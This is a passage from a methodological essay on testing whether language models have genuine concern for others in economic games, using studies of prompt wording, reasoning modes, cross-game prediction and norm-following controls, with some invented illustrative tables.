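| Layout of earlier results | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the prose persona and in 23.0 per cent with the bullet list. A researcher who had tried only one layout could have concluded that the model was very cooperative or that it rarely cooperated, depending on the layout.

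These numbers overstate what rewording would do to a gift. Two copies of a model react to each other, so one early defection can lead to more defections in later rounds. Against four fixed opponents, the same change of layout moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, about a third as much as against a copy of itself. The personas also differed slightly in content. The prose version told the model to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", and the list version ended with a separate instruction to be strategic and competitive. Finally, the program counted a reply as a defection if it still couldn't read it after one retry, so a layout that produced more unreadable replies would have lowered the measured cooperation rate.

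Every persona included an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff. Cooperation in these games was therefore a strategy for earning points, and we can learn little from its instability about whether the model cares about the other player. The audits are useful as a warning about how much a seemingly trivial choice of layout can change a model's behaviour, and how much this effect varies between models.

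A prompt's reply format can also suggest an answer. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) showed seven models a pre-filled number and had them decide how much to take from a shared resource. The models' choices moved towards the number, even when it was 26, which no theory of the game recommends. A model could follow the number closely under one wording and almost ignore it under another. Adding "select whatever number you prefer" weakened the effect. A dictator game prompt that illustrates the reply format with "for example, 50" could similarly move answers towards 50, so the example should vary or be left out.

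### A game in which wording mattered less

Other experiments found steadier behaviour. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026), eight models played the centipede game. Two players take turns, and a pot that starts at 40 points grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, a player can either pass or end the game by taking three quarters of the pot and leaving the other player a quarter. If the players pass on all six turns, they get nothing in one variant and 140 points each in the other.

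Play differed much more between models than between prompts, and it held up when the labels of the players and the two moves were swapped. But three of the eight models mostly failed a comprehension test about the payoffs, and most models hardly responded to whether the game ended in nothing or in an even split, although people do. Play that stays the same when the payoffs change can't be a response to those payoffs, so some of this stability is evidence against a preference.

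In the variant with the even split, the last turn is in effect a dictator game. The player can take 180 points and leave the other player 60, or pass and leave both with 140. Passing gives up 40 points and gains the other player 80. GPT-5.1 always passed. In the variant that ended in nothing, where passing on the last turn would have hurt both players, it was much more likely to take in the later turns. Its behaviour changed with the payoffs and not with the labels, as we would expect if it cared about the other player's payoff. We would also expect this if it wanted equal payoffs or a larger total, or if it followed a rule of cooperating whenever that ends well.

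When Saponara and colleagues measured the models' regard for others directly, the results were less stable. They used a standard questionnaire in which the model chooses six times among nine ways to divide points between itself and another participant. Listing the nine options in reverse order lowered the measured regard for others on average, but raised GPT-5.4's. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4's answers changed from self-interested to prosocial when it was asked to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own, but a model's prediction of someone else's choice need not match what it would choose itself.

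### Comparing the effect of wording with the effect of payoffs

A researcher can compare the effects of wording and payoffs by varying both and measuring how much of the variation in gifts each explains. The next table does this for four invented models, each with 100 tokens to divide. Each cell gives the number of tokens passed when a token is worth 0.25, 1 and 4 points to the recipient. The three wordings differ only in ways that should not matter.

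| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Share explained by payoffs | Share explained by wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 16, 46, 76 | 20, 50, 80 | 24, 54, 84 | 98% | 2% |
| D | 16, 20, 24 | 46, 50, 54 | 76, 80, 84 | 2% | 98% |
| E | 20, 50, 80 | 50, 50, 50 | 80, 50, 20 | 0% | 0% |
| F | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 | undefined | undefined |

For model C, the average gifts at the three multipliers are 20, 50 and 80, and the overall average is 50. The squared differences from 50 are 900, 0 and 900, which add up to 1,800. Multiplying by the three wordings gives 5,400. The average gifts under the three wordings are 46, 50 and 54, and the same calculation gives 96. The total variation is 5,496, so payoffs explain 5,400/5,496 of it, or 98 per cent.

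C gives more when the recipient gains more from each token, and rewording the game changes its gifts by only a few tokens. This is evidence that C has a preference about the recipient's payoff. How much D gives depends mainly on the wording, and making each token worth sixteen times as much to the recipient raises its gift by only eight tokens. An estimate of how much weight D gives the recipient's payoff would therefore depend almost entirely on which wording the researcher used.

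An analysis that looked at wording and multiplier separately would miss the effect of wording on E. E gives more at higher multipliers under wording 1, always gives half under wording 2, and equalises the payoffs under wording 3. Its average gift is 50 at every multiplier and under every wording. Its gifts vary only with the combination of wording and multiplier, because each wording gives E a different aim. Dong and colleagues ran a check of this kind that allowed each story to raise or lower all choices by a fixed amount. The stories then explained an extra 7.6 per cent of the variation on average, or 3.4 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. That check would not detect the effect of wording on E, but predicting the choices in a held-out wording would.

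F's answers never vary, and they fit a habit or norm of halving as well as they fit regard for the recipient. The two steadiest models in Einwiller and colleagues' study look like F, but the amount a model gave up for each unit the recipient gained never changed there, so they could be like C or E instead.

The shares also depend on which payoffs the researcher tries. If the multipliers ranged only from 0.9 to 1.1, payoffs would explain much less of C's variation, even though C had not changed. If only the sum varied, as in the Chicago dictator game, a model that always gave half would seem to respond strongly to payoffs, since half of $2,000 is more than half of $250. With real models, some variation also comes from randomness in the replies, so the researcher needs several runs per cell to separate it out.

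### When stable answers come from memory

A model can give the same answer to many versions because it recognises the game behind all of them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, using a game in which two players earn points for picking the same word. They showed 14 models the instructions and asked whether the setup resembled anything in social science. Most of the models identified a coordination game and knew the best move after a success. They expect that models would still recognise the game from its payoffs if the labels were disguised.

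The dictator game is at least as famous and has a simpler structure. A researcher can ask the model the same question about each version, in a separate conversation. If the model names the dictator game every time, stable gifts across versions are no evidence against a memorised result. But recognising the game doesn't prove that the model copied its answer, since economists also recognise it and can still give sincerely.

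Answers can also stay stable under rewording because they are already near a limit. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project, and Llama-3.3-70B's average contribution went from 93.5 to 94.0 per cent of the maximum. A friendlier story could not have raised it much further, and the retold version was run only once.

### How much instability defeats the claim

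A model whose answers change with the wording may still have a preference. It may have misunderstood one of the versions, which comprehension questions in that version's wording can reveal. It may also be nearly indifferent between the options, so that small changes affect its choice.

People's choices also change when a game is reworded. In *Behavioural economics has been missing a crucial variable* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), Valerio Capraro argues that people respond partly to how a choice is described, and that researchers shouldn't try to remove this effect as noise. If he is right, few people would pass a test that required identical choices in all equivalent versions, and it would be strange to conclude that those who failed don't care about anyone else.

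A fairer test is whether the giver puts some weight on the recipient's payoff in every neutral version. If the giver maximizes √k + w√r, where k is the giver's payoff and r the recipient's, the share given determines the weight w. The classroom averages of 35 and 52 per cent correspond to weights of 0.73 and 1.04. The instructions changed how much the students gave, but the weight stayed well above zero under all of them. A model with the same range would still have an other-regarding preference, but its strength could not be given to two decimal places.

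The claim fails if the weight drops to about zero in some versions that differ only in irrelevant ways and that the model demonstrably understands. It also fails if the response to price reverses direction, as E's does, because no single disposition towards the recipient's payoff fits both patterns. Instability like D's damages the claim almost as much. A model whose gifts depend more on the wording than on a sixteenfold change in the recipient's gain may respond slightly to the recipient, but a researcher couldn't use that to predict what it will do next.

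Researchers should set these limits and decide which versions count as neutral before they see the gifts. Otherwise they could too easily decide afterwards that a version with inconvenient results must have changed the meaning.

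## Predicting choices in new settings

An estimate of how much weight a model gives to the recipient's payoff should predict what the model will do in games it has not yet played. In this test, the payoffs, the rules and the other players all change, and only the estimated preference stays fixed. Portability is a less demanding test because it changes the story around a game but not the payoffs.

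A model can follow a rule such as "split equally" however a game is reworded, because every version still offers an equal split, but new games often don't offer one. Suppose a model has to choose between 60 points for itself with 10 for another player, and 50 points for itself with 90 for the other. Neither option is an equal split, so the rule gives no clear answer. The player with the score √k + 0.93√r, where k is its own payoff and r the other player's, takes the second option, which scores 15.9 against 10.7. If a model keeps choosing as its fitted score predicts in unpublished games, memorised results can't explain its choices, and neither can most simple rules.

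### Why a failed prediction has several explanations

In most games other than the dictator game, choices also depend on what the model expects others to do, how far ahead it plans, and how often it makes mistakes. A wrong prediction may therefore come from any of these, even if the estimated preference is right.

DeepSeek-V3's giving in one game seems, at first, to be a poor predictor of its giving in another. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked the model, which has no built-in reasoning, to divide 100 points with a partner, and it gave away 48.8 on average. They also had it play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either kept 100 points or gave them to the other, who received double. Although giving benefited the partner twice as much per point in this game, DeepSeek-V3 gave in only 3 of 100 trials.

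The two results can still fit one preference. The score √k + w√r reproduces the gift of 48.8 with w = 0.98. If the partner gives, giving leaves both players with 200 points and scores 27.9, while keeping leaves the model with 300 and the partner with nothing, and scores 17.3. If the partner keeps, giving leaves the model with nothing and the partner with 300, and scores 16.9, while keeping leaves each with 100 and scores 19.8. The model should therefore give only if it thinks the partner is more than about 21 per cent likely to give. Unless we know what DeepSeek-V3 expected, its 3 per cent doesn't refute the estimate.

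A change in what a model expects of the other player can be enough to make it cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine defected almost every time. As the stated similarity rose, six of them went from never cooperating to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at between 60 and 80 per cent similarity. The payoffs were the same throughout. A second model classified the players' written reasoning and found that they emphasised their own gain at every similarity level and mostly didn't mention the total gain. Most of this cooperation apparently came from expecting a similar player to make the same choice.

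Planning can have the same effect. Suppose that in a repeated game each token contributed costs the giver 0.4 tokens and brings the partner 0.8, and that the partner copies the giver's previous contribution. A selfish player who plans ahead contributes everything until the last round, because each token contributed earns 0.8 one round later. A selfish player who considers only the current round contributes nothing, although neither player cares about the partner.

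The length of the play history in the prompt can change how often a model cooperates. In one social dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87 per cent of the time with no history and 25 per cent with the longest history, while Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated at every length.

### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Abels and colleagues tried to separate these influences by estimating them all at once, in what they call the Preference-Behavior Model. Its first part is a utility function:

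U = (1/10) × {M[(1 − s)k + s·r] − Q|k − r| + V·E}

Here k is the model's total payoff, r is its partner's, and E is an environmental outcome that the game shows but doesn't count in anyone's earnings. M is the weight on money, and s is the share of that weight on the partner's payoff, so a player with s = 0 is selfish and one with s = 0.5 weights both payoffs equally. Q is the weight on the gap between the payoffs, positive for a player who dislikes inequality and negative for one who likes it. V is the weight on the environment. M, V and the absolute value of Q add up to 1.

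The second part describes how a player with these preferences chooses. One parameter discounts later rounds, and another gives the probability that the player considers only the current round. A precision parameter sets how reliably the player picks better options. If an option is worth 0.2 more than another, a player with a precision of 20 picks it about 55 times as often. A fourth parameter makes the player more or less likely to repeat the previous action. The last parameter, the lapse rate, is the probability that the player picks at random from the available actions.

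The researchers fitted both parts together to find combinations that made the observed choices likely. If a small contribution could come from either selfishness or poor planning, the estimate of s becomes more uncertain instead of shifting to account for the whole effect.

Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three social dilemmas. Each game lasted one to five rounds, with ten new tokens per round. In the public goods game, a contributed token returns less than a token to the contributor but more than a token to the two players together. In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, both players draw on a stock that regrows and can collapse. The partner was a script, and the prompt disclosed its rule so the models didn't have to guess what it would do.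 Each game had 500 random scenarios, and 100 of these ran ten times to show how much the models' choices varied.

The same models also answered 15 instruments for measuring preferences, with 220 menus of options in all. Ten of the instruments were already established, and Abels and colleagues designed the other five for this study. They repeated everything with 24 role profiles, such as a character who cares only about other people's material outcomes, and with no role.

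### What carried over between settings

Without a role, all three models had an estimated s of about 0.5 on the instruments but close to zero in every game.

In a public goods game, if each token contributed lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.4 and raises the partner's by 0.8, a player with s = 0.5 and no other concerns gains 0.2 in utility per token and should contribute all ten, while a player with s = 0 should contribute none. Contributing raises utility only when s is above 1/3, so the two estimates lead to opposite predictions. To test such predictions, Abels and colleagues used only the final round, where planning ahead cannot affect choices. In every game, each model's actual choices earned it more than the instruments had predicted.

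This is the best direct evidence so far that apparent generosity in questionnaires and one-off divisions may not predict what a model does elsewhere. We would also expect an s of 0.5 and hardly any concern for inequality from a model that simply picks the largest total, so the instruments may have measured the ability to add up payoffs rather than concern for others.

But there are other explanations. Each game had only one wording, which described the choice as a community contribution, and wording can matter a lot, as we have seen. The partner in the games also followed a fixed rule that the model could read, and a model might reasonably care less about such a partner than about the passive recipient in the instruments.

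Roles carried over much better. The correlation between the estimated weights and the weights the role descriptions called for was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 on the instruments. In the games, characters meant to be wholly selfish had an average s of 0.05, and characters meant to care only about others had 0.93. The models blurred finer differences. Intended money weights of one third and one half both came out slightly below one half in the games.

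Abels and colleagues then predicted choices in scenarios they had left out of the fitting. The jointly fitted model did better than versions that fixed the preferences at the intended values, on every measure and in every game. Removing the parameters for imperfect choice also made the predictions worse, so an estimate of preferences that assumes perfect play will be wrong to some extent.

The hardest test used parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict a model's choices in another. In most of the 18 combinations of model and pair of games, these parameters predicted the model's actual choice more often than a perfect planner with the preferences described in the role prompt. This included every prediction of the collective-risk dilemma. The exceptions were Qwen's choices in the common-pool dilemma and Muse's choices in the public goods game when the parameters came from the common-pool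 dilemma. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk dilemma were the best at predicting choices in the other games.

This is encouraging for the method, but it is weaker evidence about preferences that the prompt didn't assign. The transfer scores are averages over 23 characters assigned in the prompt, so they show that a model playing one of these characters behaves similarly from one game to the next. The perfect planner is also easy to beat on some measures, because it gives almost no probability to any choice but the best one. The transfer comparison did not include a simple rule, such as always contributing five tokens.

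### Self-ratings and forced choices

Asking the model about itself would be an easier way to predict its behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compares three measures of altruism in 24 models. In a word-association test, the models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest. In 17 scenarios, they chose between a self-focused and an other-focused option, such as keeping $10 or splitting it $5 each. They also rated themselves on 15 statements about altruism.

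The average association score was 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6 per cent of the time, with rates ranging from 48 per cent for Mistral Nemo to 85 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5 per cent of the maximum.

Across 24 models, none of the correlations between the three measures differed reliably from zero. Word associations correlated with choices at 0.22 and with self-ratings at 0.34, and self-ratings correlated with choices at 0.36. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. In the pilot, which had eight models, the correlation between associations and choices was −0.63, which shows how unreliable estimates from such small samples are.

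Andric concludes that models overrate their own altruism by 12 percentage points. The scales don't quite support that, because a model that rates itself 5.65 out of 7, the average here, hasn't predicted that it will choose the altruistic option in 77.5 per cent of scenarios. Asking each model how often it would choose that option would have given a prediction to check.

In the scenarios, Andric also asked the models to advise a friend so that they would be less evasive. A model loses nothing by advising a friend to give away $100, so the 65.6 per cent is a better measure of the advice models give than of their own willingness to give. Forcing a choice was still useful, because in an earlier version with a balanced third option, every model chose the balanced one every time.

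### Cooperation when nothing can come of it

Repeated games offer another check, because kindness in the last round cannot earn future cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games. Cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

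Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly full cooperation and still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro began at 86.9 per cent, stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth round, and then dropped to zero. The two models behaved similarly for nine rounds, but Gemini's cooperation in those rounds did not predict what it would do in the last, when it could no longer gain from cooperating. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may not have worked through what the last round implies.

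de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, ran a very similar experiment over 20 rounds with scripted partners. Their payoffs were those of Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma with two points added to each, so cooperation cost and gave exactly as much. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation.

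A researcher who used Affonso's data to predict that Gemini would defect in the last round would therefore have been wrong here. The two settings differed in reputations, partners and wording, and possibly in the version of Gemini.

The payoffs also help show what kind of preference could explain Claude's choices. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's score by 2 points and raises the partner's by 3. Cooperating with a defector lowers it by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. A player who put a fixed weight on each point the partner received would therefore be more willing to cooperate with defectors than with cooperators. But the models generally defected in the last round against partners who had exploited them. A dislike of unequal payoffs fits better, since matching the partner's move gives both players the same number of points. A rule of treating others as they have treated you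 also fits better.

Affonso found that models demanded about as much in bargaining whether they cooperated often or rarely, and treats cooperation and bargaining demands as separate traits. But the same paper describes OpenAI's newest models as less cooperative, less generous in their offers and more demanding than Anthropic's, so the two may be connected at the level of the developer.

A preference estimated in one version of a model also can't be assumed to hold in the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

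### Giving before and after reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this on or off. Doing so changes the setting but not the payoffs. Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models from 2024 and 2025 in six games, with 100 trials each. The table shows the three games about cooperation.

| Model | Average gift in the dictator game | Cooperated, Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributed, public goods game |
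|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

Reasoning models gave less in every model family, but the size of the change depended on the game. Cooperation nearly disappeared in two families that had almost always cooperated. Gifts in the dictator game fell much less, and even the least generous reasoning model gave about as much as people do on average.

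The average for o1 also doesn't show how its gifts varied. The model gave nothing in 16 per cent of trials, so its other gifts must have averaged 50. A mixture of 16 per cent zeros and 84 per cent even splits would have a standard deviation of 18.3 points, the figure Li and Shirado report. Reasoning switched about one reply in six from an even split to keeping everything, rather than making o1 weigh its partner's payoff a little less.

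Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the cleanest comparison because the same model can run with thinking on or off. Turning thinking on lowered its average gift from 41.0 to 32.1. The weight on the recipient, w in the score √k + w√r, fell from 0.83 to 0.69, which is still far from zero.

Li and Shirado also used prompts to make GPT-4o reason. In the public goods game, it contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered at once and in 33 per cent after 15 steps of reasoning. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. In one example, though, the model's own last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which practically decides the answer. Asking the model to reflect on its answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7 per cent, but the model may also take that request as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

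### Reasoning in newer models

The contrast is less clear among models from 2026. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that all the modern models they tested defected consistently in one-round dilemmas, including Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They suspect that developers now train all models on reasoning text, so turning reasoning off no longer brings back the older behaviour. But they told every model to maximise its own points, so the defection may only show that the models followed this instruction.

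Affonso's prompts produced a similar result for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for its thinking version. Training seems to matter more than whether thinking is turned on, and a recent model can reason and still cooperate, as some Claude models do.

Researchers who use a reasoning setting as their treatment should check that it changed how much the model reasoned. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing the effort setting barely altered the length of models' reasoning on arithmetic, and altered it only modestly elsewhere. The setting seems to limit reasoning rather than prompt more of it, so measuring the length directly is safer. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) measured it and found no general pattern of shorter reasoning for cooperating than for defecting. Which choice took longer reasoning varied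 from model to model, unless the prompt explained how to weigh social norms.

### Was the giving that disappeared a preference?

An other-regarding preference, as defined here, is a stable disposition. If a model stops giving whenever it reasons about its answer, its giving isn't stable, and a researcher couldn't use it to predict what the model will do as an agent that reasons before acting.

The reasoned answer is also more likely to reflect an understanding of the game. De Melo and colleagues tested this with a harmony game, in which cooperating is better for a player whatever the other player does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer reasoning models always did. A model that misreads the payoffs in this game may also cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma without taking into account that doing so lowers its own payoff.

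However, reasoning may replace one learned rule with another. Textbooks present defection as the solution to the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and a model with reasoning training may treat the game as an exam question. DeepSeek-R1 gave 27.6 per cent in Li and Shirado's dictator game but almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' version, where the prompt explained what a money-maximising proposer should do. The lower figure looks more like a response to the prompt's argument than evidence that the model was selfish all along.

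I would not treat either the quick or the considered answer as the model's true preference. — 

A model's answers with and without reasoning both show how it behaves under particular conditions. To tell whether either answer reflects concern for the recipient, researchers can vary the recipient's gain with reasoning on and off. If the model's gifts rise and fall with that gain in both cases, it has a preference whose strength depends on how much it reasons, as may be true of Claude 3.7. If they do so only with reasoning off, the preference is limited to that condition.

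### Writing the prediction down first

For a good test of prediction, the researcher first collects gifts from the model, varying how much it must give up for each unit the other player receives. The model version and reasoning setting should be the same as in the test. The researcher fits a score to these gifts and lists the simple rules that could also explain them, then designs a game in which the score and the rules predict different choices, and records the predictions before running it. If the game has another active player, the prompt should state that player's move, so that the model's expectations about it can't affect the result.

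Suppose a model passes 20, 50 and 80 of 100 tokens when each is worth 0.25, 1 and 4 points to the recipient. These gifts fit both maximizing √k + √r, where k is the model's points and r is the recipient's, and a habit of dividing tokens in proportion to their value to each player. More budgets of the same kind would never distinguish them.

Games in which the recipient starts with some points do separate them. In the two new games below, the model has 120 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept. In game 1, a token is worth half a point to the recipient, who starts with 15 points. In game 2, it is worth 2 points, and the recipient starts with 30. The score predicts that the model will pass 20 tokens in game 1, because the model then has 100 points and the recipient 25, and the loss in score from passing another token would equal the gain. The invented model passes 26 tokens in game 1 and 70 in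 game 2.

| Rule | Predicted gift, game 1 | Predicted gift, game 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted score, √k + √r | 20 | 75 | 5.5 |
| Divide tokens in proportion to their values | 40 | 80 | 12 |
| Always pass half the tokens | 60 | 60 | 22 |
| Maximise the total | 0 | 120 | 38 |
| Make final payoffs equal | 70 | 30 | 42 |
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 | 48 |

The score predicted the model's gifts better than the alternatives did, though not exactly. Whether an error of 5.5 is good depends on how much the model's answers vary when it gets the same question again. If repeated gifts typically differ from their average by about five tokens, no rule could do much better.

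Two games are too few for a real study. The new games should differ in more than their numbers. In one, the model could divide work instead of points, and in another, it could take from the recipient as well as give. Before the test, the researcher should drop any game that the model recognises.

The test should also be fair to the rival rules. "Always split equally" could mean equal tokens or equal final payoffs, and the table includes both because they predict very different gifts. A researcher who adjusts the score after seeing the results, for example by adding a penalty for inequality, needs another new game to test the adjusted version.

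## Separating rule-following from concern for the recipient

A model can pass every test described so far by doing what people generally consider proper. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, predicted how students would divide $10 in dictator games from the money the student would keep and how appropriate other people considered each division. Their formula left out what the recipient received. They fitted it to their own experiment and to two that other economists had run, and the weights did not differ reliably between the three, so the formula predicted choices in new settings without assuming any concern for the recipient.

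New games can reveal that a model is following a fixed rule such as "split equally", but judgments of what is proper adapt to each game. A model that follows these judgments can respond to prices, choose consistently and behave predictably in unfamiliar games, even if it doesn't care about the recipient. Language models learn from a great deal of text about proper behaviour, so following such judgments is a serious rival explanation for their generosity.

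### A score with a term for the norm

To compare the explanations, a researcher can put both into one score for an act:

score = V(k) + w × r + v × N

Here k is the chooser's own payoff, V(k) is its value to the chooser, r is the recipient's payoff, and N is how appropriate the act is, from −1 to 1. The weight w measures concern for the recipient's payoff, and v measures the wish to act appropriately. Krupka and Weber's formula is this score with w set to zero.

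Krupka and Weber measured N separately from anyone's choices, using a method that Niszczota and Antoniou later borrowed. They paid the 199 raters extra for matching the most common rating, which gave raters a reason to report the shared view instead of their own. Keeping all of the $10 received an average rating of −0.80, and splitting it evenly received 0.87. In Krupka and Weber's own experiment, the fitted weights implied that a dictator would give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of very inappropriate.

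Above the even split, the ratings fall as the gift grows, down to 0.18 for giving everything away. Each extra dollar still helps the recipient, so the proper act and the helpful act differ here. Krupka and Weber point out that someone who wants only money and approval should never give more than half, because doing so loses both. Only nine of their 106 dictators gave more than half. But the models in Einwiller and colleagues' study tended to give more than half when they didn't split evenly, which these ratings can't explain.

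A model that gives away more than half might be following a special norm for AI systems. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people still rated the even split highest when a language model made the division, but their model was dividing someone else's money. People may think an AI system should give more when the money is nominally its own.

### Where the two weights come apart

In the table, a model chooses between options A and B. Each pair lists the model's points, then the recipient's. The rule-follower has w = 0 and v = 20, the caring model has w = 0.5 and v = 0, and both give their own points a weight of 1. The ratings are invented.

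| Choice | Option A | Option B | Change in N from A to B | Rule-follower's gain from B | Caring model's gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gift | 60, 10 | 50, 50 | +1 | +10 | +10 |
| Recipient compensated anyway | 60, 50 | 50, 50 | +1 | +10 | −10 |
| Equal split helps less | 50, 50 | 50, 90 | −0.75 | −15 | +20 |
| Gift that no norm requires | 60, 10 | 50, 50 | 0 | −10 | +10 |

For the ordinary gift, the gain from choosing B is −10 + 40w + v. This gain is the same under both models, and under any other model where 40w + v = 20, such as one with w = 0.25 and v = 10. More trials with ordinary gifts can't separate w from v if appropriateness always rises in proportion to generosity, because the data then determine only the sum of the two terms.

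The other rows separate propriety from concern for the recipient. When the recipient gets 50 points either way, the model gives up its own points only for the sake of propriety, and at most v of them. When no norm favours the gift, it will give up at most 40w points. A researcher can measure both limits by raising the sacrifice from 1 point upwards in each version and recording where the model stops giving.

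These rows separate rule-following from concern only if the ratings are right for each version. Telling a model that the recipient will be compensated may also make keeping more seem proper, and then the rule-follower would choose A as well. Researchers therefore have to collect ratings for every version they run and ask raters to judge an AI's choices, because people judge the same stingy split more harshly when a language model makes it. They could also ask the model for ratings in a separate conversation, which would show what norm it has learned but not whether it acts on it.

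### Keeping the payoffs and changing the norm

Krupka and Weber ran two games that have the same possible final divisions but differ in what people consider proper. In the standard dictator game, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In their "bully" game, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. A dictator who cares only about the two final payoffs should choose the same division in both games.

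Raters judged it worse for a dictator to end with $8 by taking $3 than by giving $2. Dictators' choices fit these ratings. Excluding those who gave the recipient more than half, 37 per cent chose equal payoffs in the bully game, where they could take money, and 17 per cent did in the standard game. Recipients ended up with $3.11 on average in the bully game and $2.46 in the standard one. At least some human generosity therefore depends on the act as well as the outcome, and a researcher could run the same two games with a model.

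Changing what the prompt says about a norm is less reliable. In *Exploit or conform?*, three open models advised a user about a two-player game in which either player could pay $1.50 to earn both of them $3, sharing the cost if both paid. The prompt also gave the percentage of the community who thought that paying was good. As this percentage rose, the models generally recommended paying less often. When the user did not also have to state a belief in public, the models' cooperation collapsed at about 67 per cent. Paying stops being worthwhile for the user when the other player's chance of paying reaches that level, so the models seem to have treated the community's approval as a prediction that the other player would pay, and exploited it.

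The trend reversed when the user said they cared about conforming and being consistent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same additions, the models advised users to endorse cooperation publicly but almost never advised them to cooperate. A model's statement that people ought to share is therefore poor evidence that its choices follow that norm.

### Taking the benefit away

Researchers who study animals have long had to tell generosity from habit. In the prosocial choice task, an animal chooses between an option that feeds only itself and one that also feeds a partner, with no loss to itself. An animal might favour the second option because it likes the sight of more food, so experimenters repeat the task with the partner's compartment empty. *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members* (Silk, Brosnan and colleagues, 2005) reports an early study of this kind, and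 its title states the conclusion.

The bonobos in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* chose the sharing option in 53 per cent of trials when a partner could get the food and 49 per cent when none could, which is not a reliable difference. The position of the partner's food affected their choices much more. Comparing choices with and without a partner did reveal a difference in *Guinea baboons are strategic cooperators*, where experimenters swapped the meanings of the two symbols that the baboons chose between. With a partner present, eight of 18 baboons learned to switch symbols so that the partner kept being fed. None learned to switch when there was no partner.

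Using an empty compartment as the control removes both the partner and the partner's gain. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* therefore recommends a stricter control, in which the partner is present but can't reach the food. Chimpanzees in one study chose the sharing option just as often in that condition, so their apparent generosity didn't depend on the partner's gain. Dogs in another study gave more food to familiar partners who could reach it.

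The words "another player" in a prompt may be enough to make a model split tokens evenly, just as the mere presence of a companion can make an animal more active around food. Removing the second player would change those words as well as the payoffs. It is better to keep the second player and change one sentence, so that tokens passed are "added to the other player's total" in one version and "deleted" in the other.

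Zhang and colleagues came close to a control in which giving doesn't benefit the recipient. In their prompt, the other player gets only 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up, and lowering that to zero would complete the control. Johnson and Obradovich varied the recipient, but all of their recipients stood to gain.

If a model stops giving when the tokens it gives away are destroyed, its gifts in the ordinary game are not just a habit of picking a certain number or a rule that it applies blindly. But a model that follows norms might stop too, since few people would think it proper to destroy money. If the model still gives away 46 of 100 tokens, its gift in the ordinary game is very weak evidence of concern for the other player. The model may also have missed the changed sentence in the prompt, so a researcher should ask it what the other player will receive.

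The prompt also shouldn't mention what the recipient wants. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds shared only when an adult said she wanted the food, so they may have been obeying her. Developers train assistants to do as they are asked, so including "the other player hopes for a generous share" in the prompt would test compliance.

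### Warm glow and the recipient who is already provided for

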